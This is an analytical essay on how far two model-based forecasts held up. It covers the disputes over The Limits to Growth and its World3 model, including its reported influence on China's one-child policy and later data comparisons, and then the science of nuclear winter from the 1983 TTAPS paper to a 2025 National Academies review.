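Passell and his co-reviewers also accused the team of fixing the result in advance. In the model, population and industry could keep growing exponentially, but technology could improve only by a set amount, so growth was certain to overtake it. Recycling and new discoveries could stretch resources only so far, crop yields could double only once, and pollution per unit of output could fall by at most three-quarters.

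The arithmetic supports them. If output grows by 4% a year, cutting pollution per unit of output once, to a quarter of its level, delays any given level of total pollution by ln(4) / 0.04, or about 35 years. But if engineers keep reducing pollution per unit by 4% every year, total pollution never rises. So the result depends on whether technology can keep improving as fast as the economy grows, and the team had assumed that it could not.

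A group at the University of Sussex tested this idea in *Models of Doom* (1973), which American Scientist calls the most carefully argued rebuttal. The group reran the MIT models with technology that improved a little each year, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

The team believed that such progress would be too expensive. They had written in 1972 that no new technology is free and that each further gain tends to cost more than the last. To grow 34% more food between 1951 and 1966, farmers had to increase their yearly spending on tractors by 63%, their investment in nitrate fertilizer by 146% and their use of pesticides by 300%. A sugar plant that removed all the organic waste from its water would pay 100 times as much as one that removed 30%. In its published reply to the Sussex group, the team added that the two sides held different views of humanity's place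 in the world, and that it saw no objective way to settle the matter.

Nobody could show in 1972 that every technology would keep improving forever, and the team was right that the Sussex result also rested on an assumption. But if the disagreement was really between two views of humanity, the team's forecast of collapse came at least as much from their own view as from the computer. The team could still use World3 to show how several limits might interact, and how dangerous long delays could be if technology fell behind.

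### Measurement without data

Nordhaus made the best-known complaint about evidence in his 1973 paper *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. He was directly criticising Forrester's World2, but Bardi, who has written a history of the controversy, thinks he was also criticising the MIT team's study. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had based his equations on intuition instead of estimating them from observations. In particular, he argued that Forrester's assumptions about population growth did not fit data from real countries.

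Forrester replied that Nordhaus had made the wrong comparison. An equation in the model describes how birth rates respond to one cause while all others stay the same, but real countries differ in many ways, so their figures mix the effects of several causes. This is a reasonable defense of that equation, though it doesn't supply the missing measurements. The MIT team did use more data than Forrester. For example, they based the link between income and family size on birth rates around the world and on surveys of how many children people wanted.

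Other parts of World3 were little more than guesses. The team admitted that they had almost no global data on how pollution affects lifespan. They tried several curves and chose one in which pollution had almost no effect at ten times its 1970 level but a large effect at a hundred times. They argued that the choice of curve hardly changed the overall pattern, and more generally that changing the numbers might move the date of a collapse but would not remove it, because the structure of the feedback loops mattered more. They added that politicians would have to use some model anyway, and that most relied on mental models nobody else could inspect.

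The last argument is a good reason to publish a rough model, but not to trust its conclusions. The historical check also could not confirm the equations that cause the collapses. World3 roughly matched the years from 1900 to 1970, but those equations describe conditions outside that period. By 1970, hardly any of the resources had been used, and pollution had never reached a hundred times its 1970 level.

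### Would it be wise to stop growth?

Henry Wallich, another Yale economist, doubted the remedy even more than the forecast. He agreed that growth could not go on forever, but preferred to let it end naturally. He thought technology could solve the problems the book described, but only if growth continued. He also doubted that a world without growth could be stable. In Creative Computing (1976) he said it would require people to become "very routine-minded, with no independent thought and very little freedom".

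Meadows answered that such a society would not be a utopia but need not stagnate. People who no longer had to deal with the problems of growth might put more energy into education, art, music and religion. To explain why they would not wait for growth to end by itself, the team had compared the world to a car whose blindfolded driver follows a passenger's instructions. Because the driver reacts late, the safe course is to slow down before any obstacle appears. This argument depends on a serious obstacle being near, which the model had assumed. But Wallich had not shown that people would notice the limits in time.

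Passell and his co-reviewers thought the call to stop growth might make pollution worse. If readers believed that pollution control was useless without an end to growth, a power company could keep polluting and blame mankind. They also doubted that governments too timid to require filters on smokestacks would agree to shut down factories. The team had never called filters useless, and its stabilized run included strict pollution controls. But it held that such measures would only postpone a collapse if growth continued, which a polluter could use as an excuse.

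## How The Limits to Growth was used, and how its scenarios compare with the data

Economists disputed World3's assumptions, but some people in government took the book's warning seriously. The largest policy effect anyone has claimed for the book was in China, which limited most couples to one child from 1980 until 2015. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, particularly the Club of Rome's work.

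### Steering a population

The central figure in her account is Song Jian, a leading Chinese missile scientist who worked in control theory, the mathematics used to calculate how much thrust a rocket needs at each moment to reach its target. Geert Jan Olsder, a Dutch mathematician, had helped apply the same method to human populations. His group, inspired by the Club of Rome, imagined an island that nobody enters or leaves. A known share of each age group dies each year, so planners can adjust only the number of births. The group's problem, quoted in Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*, was to find the birth rate that would "steer" the population to a chosen mix of ages as quickly as possible.

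Song visited Olsder's university with a delegation in the spring of 1975. Olsder recalls in an interview with Waning (*How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*) that he and Song ran out of conversation, went for a beer, and ended up discussing the island, which interested Song at once. They met again in 1978 at a control-theory congress in Helsinki. Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, writes that over the next two years Song freely adapted the Club of Rome's work to China and used the prestige and resources of defense science to persuade the leadership that one child for virtually every couple was the only way out.

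Song and his colleagues used control theory to find the fastest way to reach a population target, but they had to choose the target themselves. They decided that China, which had nearly a billion people, should have 700 million or fewer by about 2080. To reach that target, women would have to have close to one child each.

Population projections over a century depend heavily on the assumed birth rate. A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each. After three generations, the number of births would nearly triple if women had three children each and fall to about a ninth if they had one. Song's warnings came from the high end of this range. According to China Daily, he calculated in 1977 that China would have four billion people by 2050 unless it limited its growth. A campaigner against the policy, writing in the Taipei Times (2023), thinks the population would have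 peaked at about 1.6 billion without any official limits.

Song also had a computer. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic of the policy, told the American radio program Marketplace (2010) that when they met at a 1979 conference in Chengdu, Song could calculate a hundred years of population figures within an hour. Hardly anyone else there could have checked his figures, and the computer's speed didn't make the birth rate he assumed any more accurate.

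### What China would have done anyway

Chinese fertility fell steeply before the one-child policy began. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, put it at nearly six children per woman in 1970 and 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. That drop was at least 70% of the decline up to the time they wrote. Chen and Huang, in *The power of the government*, give almost the same figures.

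The government achieved most of this by force, in a campaign called "later, longer, fewer". Couples had to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Local birth planning workers tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorized pregnancies to have abortions. This coercion began before Song's work, and the campaign had made his starting figure out of date. He used an average growth rate of 2.5% a year, which doubles a population in 28 years, but by 1975 the rate had dropped to 1.57%, which doubles it in about 45.

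Party leaders had their own reasons for wanting fewer births. Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, explains that Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues began considering a one-child limit in 1978 because they wanted living standards to rise quickly and feared that extra output would go to feeding extra people. Greenhalgh accepts this motive too, judging by Marketplace's account of her book. According to the Taipei Times (2026), Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed the policy in 1979, a year before Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan issued their warning. Song was already presenting projections in 1979, but a Chinese history of the policy reviewed by the Harvard-Yenching Institute treats those projections as support for a decision that Deng and another senior leader, Chen Yun, dominated.

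The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), a blog post that defends the Club of Rome, rejects any connection between the Club and Song's work. It objects that none of the 294 papers at the Helsinki congress was devoted to population growth, and that a graph Song published in 1981 merely extends population trends at different birth rates. The post also questions whether Song went to Helsinki, but Olsder remembers meeting him there. The objection about the graph is a good one, because World3 includes industry, farming, resources and pollution, while Song's graph shows only population. He could still have got the belief that a crisis was near from the Club of Rome. Whyte and his co-authors, who think the policy was a disaster, agree that *The Limits to Growth* influenced him.

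The evidence for a policy effect is mostly testimony. Greenhalgh spoke to Chinese insiders, but Whyte and colleagues note that the record of how leaders reached the decision is still unclear. Song probably helped to turn a general wish for tighter birth limits into a one-child rule for nearly everyone, and made it harder to oppose. Without him, China would very likely still have limited births by force, as it was already doing. Olsder also believes the policy would have come anyway, perhaps in a different form or at a different time, though he has a personal interest in believing this.

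The difference between one child and two was still large. Western demographers showed soon afterwards that a two-child limit combined with later marriage could have met China's official target for 2000. Under the one-child limit, doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations in 1983 alone. That was about two and a half times as many sterilizations as in the worst year of India's campaign. In 1984 the government relaxed the limit in most rural areas, usually by letting couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

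Chinese officials later claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the number to a study that projected 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998 by extending the slow decline in birth rates from 1950 to 1970 as a straight line. In 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory program, the average in 1998 was 22 per thousand.

### Mansholt, Carter and Reagan

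The book's clearest documented use in Western Europe came before it was published. In February 1972 Sicco Mansholt, the Dutch European commissioner for agriculture, wrote to the Commission's president about the MIT findings. He proposed that Europe stop trying to maximize its gross national product, plan production more strictly, and favor durable and recyclable goods. The letter is strong evidence of what Mansholt thought, because he cites the study as his reason, but it changed no policy. The French Communist leader Georges Marchais made it public that spring to discredit the European Community, and Mansholt's colleague Raymond Barre argued against it. Mansholt became president of the Commission in March, for less than a year, but the Commission continued to pursue economic growth.

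In 1977, US President Jimmy Carter ordered a study of how population, resources and the environment would change by the end of the century. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (1980) warned that if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded and more polluted. *The Limits to Growth* had a documented influence on the report, whose staff compared the government's forecasting methods with World3, the book's model, and other global models. The only evidence that Carter would not have ordered a study without the book is the timing. Carter lost the election a few months after the report came out, so he had little chance to act on it.

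His successor, Ronald Reagan, used the book's title to reject its argument. In his second inaugural address, in January 1985, he said there were "no limits to growth and human progress" when people were free to follow their dreams. The speech shows what he thought of the idea, but he would have favored growth even if nobody had written the book.

The Seneca Effect claims another success in Mexico, where it says Víctor Urquidi, a Club of Rome member, persuaded President Luis Echeverría to adopt measures to lower the birth rate in the 1970s. That is plausible, but the post cites no document and qualifies the claim with "apparently".

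### Turner's thirty years

Later researchers compared World3's runs with what had happened since. Turner, who trained as a physicist and worked at Australia's national science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 runs: the standard run, the run that combined all the technical improvements, and the stabilized run.

Some of the model's quantities have no direct counterpart in official statistics, so Turner used measurable proxies that should move in a similar way. For services, which in World3 are mainly health and education, he used literacy rates and electricity use. For pollution he used the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900. For resources he counted only fuels, assuming that metals would not run short, and used high and low estimates of the original stock.

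The table gives his results as the percentage by which each run was above or below the real figure in 2000:

| Quantity | Standard run | All technologies | Stabilized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
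| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

Turner also calculated a single error for each quantity over the whole period. He squared the gap between model and data at each time step, averaged the squares, took the square root, and divided by the average of the data. An error of 0.1 means that the model was typically off by 10% of the average level. For the standard run, every error except the one for the death rate was below 0.2, and Turner concluded that the world had followed this run much more closely than the other two.

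That is a respectable result for a model from 1972, but the standard run got the population right partly by luck. Its birth rate and death rate were both too high, and the errors canceled out. Most of its misses were also too pessimistic. By 2000 the death rate was much lower than in the standard run, people had slightly more food and less pollution, and more of the world's fuel was left. Because the gaps are squared, the score is the same whether the world did better or worse than the model by a given amount. A reader could fairly take Turner's table as evidence that the world was doing better than the standard run.

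### Two tests with the newer model

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) used the version of World3 that the original team published in the 2000s. The article grew out of Herrington's Harvard master's thesis of the same title, written under the surname Branderhorst (2020). She compared ten quantities, adding human welfare and the ecological footprint, an estimate of how much land people's consumption requires. She also used more proxies than Turner, including plastic as well as carbon dioxide for pollution, metals as well as fuels for resources, and health and education spending for services. Like Turner, she compared levels, rates of change and the overall error.

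Herrington expected the standard run to match the data best, but two other runs were closest. One starts with twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes a great deal of new technology and ends in a milder decline. In both, food, industrial output and welfare stop growing within about a decade of 2021. The stabilized run matched worst, though it was often not far from the data. She warned in her thesis that a few more years of data could cancel or reverse this ranking, because for several quantities the runs separate clearly only after 2020. So her study gives more support to the claim that growth may soon stop than to the claim that a collapse will follow.

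In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) changed the model to fit the data. Their computer program varied 35 of World3's settings one at a time and kept any value that reduced the total error over roughly the last 50 years. They compared the model with data on eight quantities, using proxies such as carbon dioxide for pollution, fossil fuel consumption for resources, an education index for services, and the United Nations' Human Development Index for welfare.

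The refitting lowered the total error by 18%, from 0.332 to 0.272. The new run still overshoots and collapses, mainly because of resource depletion. Food and population peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run. Industrial output also peaks higher, but earlier, at about the time the paper came out. Pollution peaks about 50 years later. Nebel and colleagues date the collapse to between 2024 and 2030, but they warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable.

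Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm went from 20 years to more than 110. The time needed to turn land over to cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The share of working-age people in the labor force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. Adjusting settings only to reduce the error can produce such values, so a better fit then doesn't mean a more realistic model.

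The fit also remained poor for some variables. For food, industry, services, pollution and resources, the team compared yearly growth rates instead of levels. The error for food rose slightly to 1.11, which means the model's yearly growth rate for food was typically off by more than the average growth rate itself. The errors for resources and welfare also rose.

### Why the fit says little about collapse

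Neither World3's rough match with history up to 1970 nor the next thirty years of data could test the equations that cause the model's collapses. Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of the original resources were left in 2000, so extraction costs had barely begun the rise that wrecks industry in the standard run.

Pollution was also still too low for a test. In the standard run, pollution in 2000 was a little more than three times its 1970 level, but World3 assumes that it must reach 40 times the 1970 level before it cuts life expectancy by 10%. Turner acknowledged that confirming the collapse would require either a collapse or independent evidence that the model's thresholds are about right. He thought climate research was starting to provide such evidence, because scientists were finding dangerous effects at levels of carbon dioxide that the world could reach by mid-century. This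 is a better reason to worry about pollution than the model's match with past data, but it comes from climate science and doesn't depend on World3.

The data provide little information about the size of the resource stock, as Nebel and colleagues' figures show. Before refitting the model, they compared the standard run and the run with twice the resources against the data. The total errors were 0.332 and 0.347, a difference of about 5%, although the two runs collapse for different reasons. Refitting from different initial estimates of the stock gave different final estimates but nearly the same total error. All of these versions ended in overshoot and collapse, which they took as a sign that the result is robust. But they changed only the numbers in the equations, so this doesn't address the economists' objections to the equations themselves.

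The proxies for resources and pollution make the comparison even less reliable. Fossil fuel use, the proxy for resources, would fall if the fuel were running out, but also if people switched to solar power, which in World3 would amount to having almost unlimited resources. Carbon dioxide represents every lasting pollutant, although it harms people very differently from a pesticide or a heavy metal. Because these data are poor, Nebel and colleagues gave resources and pollution half the weight of population in their total error. That was reasonable, but it means the two quantities most likely to cause a collapse counted least.

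The three studies also disagree about which run is closest to the data. Turner chose the standard run, and Herrington chose two others. Nebel and colleagues used the same version of the model as Herrington but put the standard run narrowly ahead of the one with doubled resources. If such small changes in data and method can reorder the runs, none of the studies gives much reason to expect one ending rather than another.

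### What would separate the runs

The next ten years should be more informative, because the runs now diverge. The best measure to check first is industrial output per person. In the standard run and its refitted version, it falls steeply before 2030. If it is still rising then, both will have been wrong about the timing. In the two runs Herrington found closest to the data, it stops growing by the early 2030s, and in the stabilized run it levels off. If output, food and welfare per person are all still rising in 2035, the world will not have followed any of the four runs.

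Nebel and colleagues thought they could already see signs of a downturn. Human development had fallen since 2019, and in 2020 the world's death rate rose for the first time since 1964, though they noted that industrial production had not yet started to fall. But both changes came during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they concede that World3 can't reproduce such short-term shocks. The Human Development Index has since risen above its 2019 level.

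If output falls, researchers will need to work out why, since a war or a financial crisis could also be the cause. A collapse from scarce resources should begin with mining and energy companies taking a growing share of the world's investment, while fuel and metals stay expensive even as people use less of them. On Turner's lower estimate of the fuel stock, that rise in investment should become noticeable around 2030. If people are instead replacing fossil fuels, demand and prices should fall together. In a collapse from pollution, harvests would shrink despite plenty of fertilizer and machinery. In either case, life expectancy would be a better guide than the death rate, which will rise in aging countries even if people's health doesn't decline.

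If these dates pass without the predicted events, researchers can always refit the model, which is legitimate as long as they record the old date as a miss. The original team's own deadline for the end of growth is about 2070, so data from the next decade cannot refute it.

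## 1983: the science of nuclear winter, from the first model to the 2025 review

The forecast of nuclear winter, like the forecast of collapse in *The Limits to Growth*, came from a computer model. But this model dealt with smoke and sunlight, which scientists can measure far more directly than the effect of pollution on lifespans. Researchers have spent forty years testing parts of the forecast.

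The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks began this research in 1982 by estimating that forest fires after a nuclear war would make enough smoke to dim the sun for months, but they did not work out how cold it would get. Sagan and his former students James Pollack and Brian Toon took up that question after studying dust storms on Mars. Sagan (1983) recalled in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that the group had calculated how much large volcanic eruptions should cool the Earth, usually by a fraction of a degree, and that the results agreed well with measurements. They then joined Thomas Ackerman and Richard Turco, who had long studied the effects of nuclear weapons. The five became known by their initials as TTAPS.

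### From explosion to famine

The forecast depends on a chain of events, which Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, take apart step by step:

1. **Explosions.** Heat from a bomb bursting above a city ignites buildings over a wide area. The blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines, but it also blows some out.
2. **Fires.** How much burns depends on the wood, plastic, oil and asphalt in the area. With enough fuel and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air sucks in wind from every side.
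3. **Soot.** Flaming fires make black soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Smoldering ones make paler, oily smoke that matters less.
4. **Lofting.** The fire's heat carries the soot upward, and rain washes some of it out. Sunlight then warms the remaining soot and the air around it, which can lift it further.
5. **Spread.** In the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can stay for years and drift over both hemispheres.
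6. **Cold.** The soot absorbs sunlight high up, so the air there warms while the ground cools.
7. **Crop failure.** Even slight cooling can bring summer frosts. Sagan pointed out that the eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1 °C, yet 1816 became known as the year without a summer.

To estimate the smoke, researchers multiply the area burned by the amount of fuel per square meter, the share of that fuel that burns, and the share of the burned fuel that becomes smoke. The errors multiply too, so if each of these four numbers could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of sixteen.

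### What the 1983 model calculated

TTAPS published *Nuclear winter* in the journal Science in December 1983. In their main case, the baseline, the United States and the Soviet Union set off 10,400 explosions with a total force of 5,000 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). A fifth of that force fell on cities and industry. Using the assumptions that Sagan listed in *Foreign Affairs*, the smoke from the cities works out as follows, in metric tons:

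- Inner cities: 12,000 square kilometers burn, with 10 grams of fuel consumed on each square centimeter. That is 1,200 million tons of fuel, of which 1.1% rises as smoke, or 13 million tons.
- Suburbs: 230,000 square kilometers burn, with 1.5 grams consumed on each square centimeter. That is 3,450 million tons of fuel, of which 3.6% rises as smoke, or 124 million tons.

Wildfires brought the total to about 225 million tons. TTAPS fed this smoke, and dust from explosions at ground level, into a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air and so has no winds to carry warm sea air inland. In the model, the average temperature of northern inland areas fell to about −20 °C within a month. It stayed below freezing for about three months and had not returned to normal when the calculation stopped at 300 days.

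A much smaller war gave a similar result. In this case, 1,000 bombs with a total force of 100 megatons, under 1% of the world's arsenals, exploded over city centers, and inland temperatures stayed below freezing for two months. Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile critique from 1985, objected that the team had doubled the fuel for this case and raised the share that became smoke. By Sagan's figures, the fuel burned on each square centimeter of inner city was the same in both cases, but the share that rose as smoke was three times as high in the smaller war, at 3.3%. The objection about smoke was fair, and the higher share was part of the reason the smaller war looked so dangerous.

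Sagan admitted that the model was crude. He reported preliminary estimates that winds would reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C, but left this correction out to provide "a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that would make things worse, such as soot staying up longer once it had warmed the upper air. A margin of safety in a forecast makes the danger look greater than the forecaster's own best estimate.

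### A threshold and a publicity campaign

Sagan's most important specific claim was a threshold of "very roughly" 500 to 2,000 warheads, which he thought would be enough to trigger the climatic catastrophe. The two superpowers then had about 18,000 strategic warheads and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds. He put the equivalent threshold for smoke at about 100 million tons, released almost all at once. He expected only minor effects below that threshold and rapidly worsening ones above it.

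The public heard about the findings before most scientists could read the paper. Sagan's article appeared on 30 October 1983 in Parade, which reached more than 10 million Americans. A two-day conference in Washington began the next day, but Science did not publish the paper until 23 December. According to Reason, the conference organizers had hired a public relations firm in April, and the campaign cost $100,000. Almost 100 scientists had discussed the work at a meeting in Massachusetts that April, but other experts had to wait nearly eight weeks after the Parade article to check the details.

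Sagan was the public face of the theory, although Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that he was not a major scientific contributor to the TTAPS paper. He was also the most willing to discuss extinction. A companion paper on biology, with Paul Ehrlich as first author, concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded", presenting it only as a possibility, as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had. Sagan argued that even a small chance of extinction mattered enormously, because extinction would prevent the births of some 500 trillion people over the next ten million years. By that count, it would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

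### Why the weight of soot matters so much

If *m* grams of soot spread evenly over *A* square meters, and each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of *k* square meters, the share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−km/A).

The Earth's surface measures about 510 trillion square meters, so 150 million tons of soot comes to 0.29 grams per square meter. The table uses two values for *k*: 5, which is reasonable and cautious, and 7.5, which is often closer to measurements of fresh soot.

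| Soot over the whole globe | Sunlight let through, *k* = 5 | Sunlight let through, *k* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tons | 95% | 93% |
| 50 million tons | 61% | 48% |
| 100 million tons | 38% | 23% |
| 150 million tons | 23% | 11% |

If the 150 million tons stayed over the Northern Hemisphere, as most of it might in the first weeks, only about 5% of direct sunlight would reach the ground at the lower value of *k*, close to the "few percent" of normal light that TTAPS reported. The formula is only a rough guide, since it ignores scattered light and assumes the sun is directly overhead.

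The table shows no threshold. At the lower value of *k*, the first 50 million tons block about 39% of the light, the next 50 million another 24%, and the next 50 million about 15% more, so the loss of light per ton is greatest at the beginning. Temperature and crops may respond more abruptly than light does, since a plant can survive at 1 °C and die at −1 °C, but that possibility is a weak basis for expecting only minor effects below 100 million tons. If there is no threshold, cutting arsenals as Sagan proposed would reduce the danger without removing it.

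### Nuclear autumn

Critics soon attacked the assumption that smoke would cover the hemisphere instantly and evenly. Reason argued that any gaps in the cloud would let in much more light, and the formula supports this. If all 150 million tons hung over half the globe, an average of 53% of the light would get through instead of 23%. Critics also complained that the model ignored the heat stored in the oceans and underestimated how much smoke rain would remove.

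Reason argued less convincingly that the world's fires already produce about as much smoke each year as the baseline war would, without disaster. But ordinary smoke enters the lower atmosphere throughout the year and soon washes out. If it lasts a week on average, only about 4 million tons are in the air at any time.

More realistic models supported part of the criticism. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Thompson and Schneider (1986) drew on work with a three-dimensional model, in which winds moved the smoke and the sea warmed the land. They found much milder cooling than TTAPS had, closer to a nuclear autumn than a winter, and judged the most apocalyptic outcomes extremely unlikely. But they thought a failed monsoon or a lost growing season could still starve people far from the war.

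Other critics were harsher. Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in The Wall Street Journal, and grouped it with the "Population Bomb". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. It also quotes George Rathjens of MIT, who called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. In his 1983 article, Sagan had thanked Rathjens for discussing or reviewing a draft.

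Scientists meanwhile tried to replace guesses with measurements. In late 1986, Science Musings (1986) reports, researchers from the US Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure how much sunlight it blocked. In January 1990 the TTAPS team reviewed the new evidence. Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, made three important changes to their earlier figures:

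- The amount of some fuels, especially construction lumber, was only a third to a half of the first estimates.
- The average share of burned fuel that became soot was five or six times higher, because plastics and oil make so much of it.
- Rain falling through the rising smoke would immediately remove at most 10 to 25% of the soot, compared with the 25 to 50% of smoke they had assumed in 1983.

The team concluded that these changes largely canceled out and that the predicted effects had changed little. That is hard to reconcile with the 1983 figures. Three-dimensional models now gave an average summer cooling of 10 to 20 °C on land at northern mid-latitudes, with up to 35 °C in some places. In 1983 Sagan had written of drops of 30 or 40 °C, averaged over all northern land away from the coasts. Some of the difference arises because the new averages included coasts, but the typical cooling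 had still shrunk considerably, perhaps by half. The humanitarian warning held up better than the image of a frozen planet, because a summer 10 °C colder than usual would still destroy harvests across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

### The Kuwaiti oil fires

A year later the team could test its ideas on a real disaster. Iraqi forces had occupied Kuwait and threatened to set fire to its oil wells. In January 1991 Sagan and Turco warned publicly that smoke from the wells could affect the climate far beyond the Persian Gulf. On ABC's *Nightline*, Sagan said that the smoke might reach the stratosphere and have effects like Tambora's, including damage to harvests in South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer replied that it would rise only about 3,000 feet and that rain would remove it within days.

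Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells, and crews did not put out the last fire until November. Under the thickest smoke it was dark at noon and several degrees colder than usual, but the smoke had no noticeable effect on the world's climate. Most of it stayed at around 10,000 feet, and some reached 20,000 feet, less than half the height of the stratosphere over Kuwait. Singer had guessed too low about the smoke's height, but he was much closer than Sagan about the consequences.

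Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke of the University of Washington measured the smoke from aircraft that spring. They found less smoke than scientists had expected, and it was also less black, stayed lower and disappeared sooner. Each day the fires burned about 4.6 million barrels of oil, or roughly 630,000 tons, and released about 3,400 tons of soot, a yield of about 0.5%. The year before, the TTAPS team had estimated a yield of 3 to 10% for burning oil. At the measured rate, the wells would have taken four years to produce 5 million tons of soot.

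The smoke stayed low mainly because the heat was spread out among many wells. Each burning well sent up a narrow plume that mixed with the surrounding air and cooled before it could rise far, whereas a city-wide firestorm would release its heat in one huge column. The smoke also thinned too quickly for sunlight to heat it and lift it much further, and its particles took up water, which helped clouds remove them.

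Sagan later counted the warning among his mistakes in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*. Oil wells in a desert burn very differently from a city, so the failed forecast does not refute nuclear winter. But Sagan had made the comparison himself, and he had been wrong about the amount of soot and how high it would rise, both of which also matter to nuclear winter. Later fires gave more support to the idea that sunlight can lift smoke. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometers and rose to 23 over the next two months as the sun warmed it. Smoke can therefore lift itself if enough of it gets high enough, but not enough of the Kuwaiti smoke did.

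### Smaller wars, larger models

Research almost stopped after the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and their colleagues studied a hypothetical war in which India and Pakistan dropped 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other's cities. They put about 5 million tons of soot into a modern model that linked the atmosphere, land and sea. In the model, the world cooled by an average of 1.25 °C, the cooling lasted for years, and rainfall fell by 10%, according to Scouras and colleagues. They thus predicted serious harm from 100 small weapons, a fifth of the number at the low end of Sagan's threshold.

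The group also modeled a large war that put 150 million tons of soot into the air. In the simulation, the global average temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C for years and was still 4 °C below normal after a decade. TTAPS had forecast a more sudden freeze, but Sagan had expected temperatures to recover within months to a few years. In the newer model, the cold was milder at first but ruined many more harvests, because the soot rose higher and stayed longer.

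In most of these studies, however, researchers chose how much soot to put into the upper air at the start, then calculated what happened. For the India–Pakistan war, they assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometers, as at Hiroshima. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires themselves. They used the same war scenario and climate model as an earlier study by Michael Mills and colleagues, which had found cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and up to 1.6 °C after five years. The Los Alamos team's simulated fires sent much less soot into the stratosphere, and "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect".

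Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. They argued that a dense South Asian city would contain more fuel than the team had assumed and could produce a firestorm, which would carry far more smoke into the upper air. Both sides had used the same climate model, so they disagreed almost entirely about how cities burn.

In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, simulated the same war. The smoke rose high enough to cool the climate more than in the Los Alamos study, but the effects did not last as long as Mills and colleagues had calculated. The team also found that the amount of fuel strongly affected how high the smoke rose. Both sides could therefore be right about the fires they modeled and still not know which kind a war would cause.

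Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes much of the disagreement to scientists' employers. He argues that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories play it down because a climate disaster would undermine the case for being able to strike first. The pattern is real, especially for the 1980s, and readers should take it into account, but the Livermore result doesn't fit it well. Groups that oppose nuclear weapons also have interests, and some, such as Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, have paid for some of the studies. A study's funding is a reason to check its assumptions about fuel, which readers can do without guessing at motives.

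### How many people might starve?

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues made the most widely quoted estimate of famine after a nuclear war. They combined climate results with models of crops and fisheries and assumed that countries would stop trading food. They estimated that more than five billion people could starve within two years if a war between the United States and Russia put 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere. They also estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion, but they assumed a much larger war than the 2007 study had, with bigger bombs and up to 47 million tons of soot. For 5 million tons, they estimated about 250 million deaths.

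These forecasts depend on two large assumptions. Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot as given, so their work does not show whether that much would reach the stratosphere. They also had to guess how people would behave. Deaths would be fewer if governments rationed food, fed people the grain now given to animals or kept some trade going. But war and panic could stop food from reaching people even where farms still produced it.

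### What the 2025 review settled

In June 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a review that Congress had requested in 2021. It proposes four war scenarios for future study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest involves about a fifth as many explosions as the TTAPS baseline, because arsenals have shrunk and the committee assumed that countries would use only half of what they have. The committee left out radioactive fallout, ran no models of its own and did not say how much any of the four wars would cool the planet.

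According to Ross, existing studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if large volumes of soot reached the upper atmosphere. The National Academies describe scientists' ability to simulate the climate system as "relatively robust". The second half of the TTAPS argument, that high-altitude soot would cool the surface, therefore now has good support, even though models no longer produce the freeze forecast in 1983.

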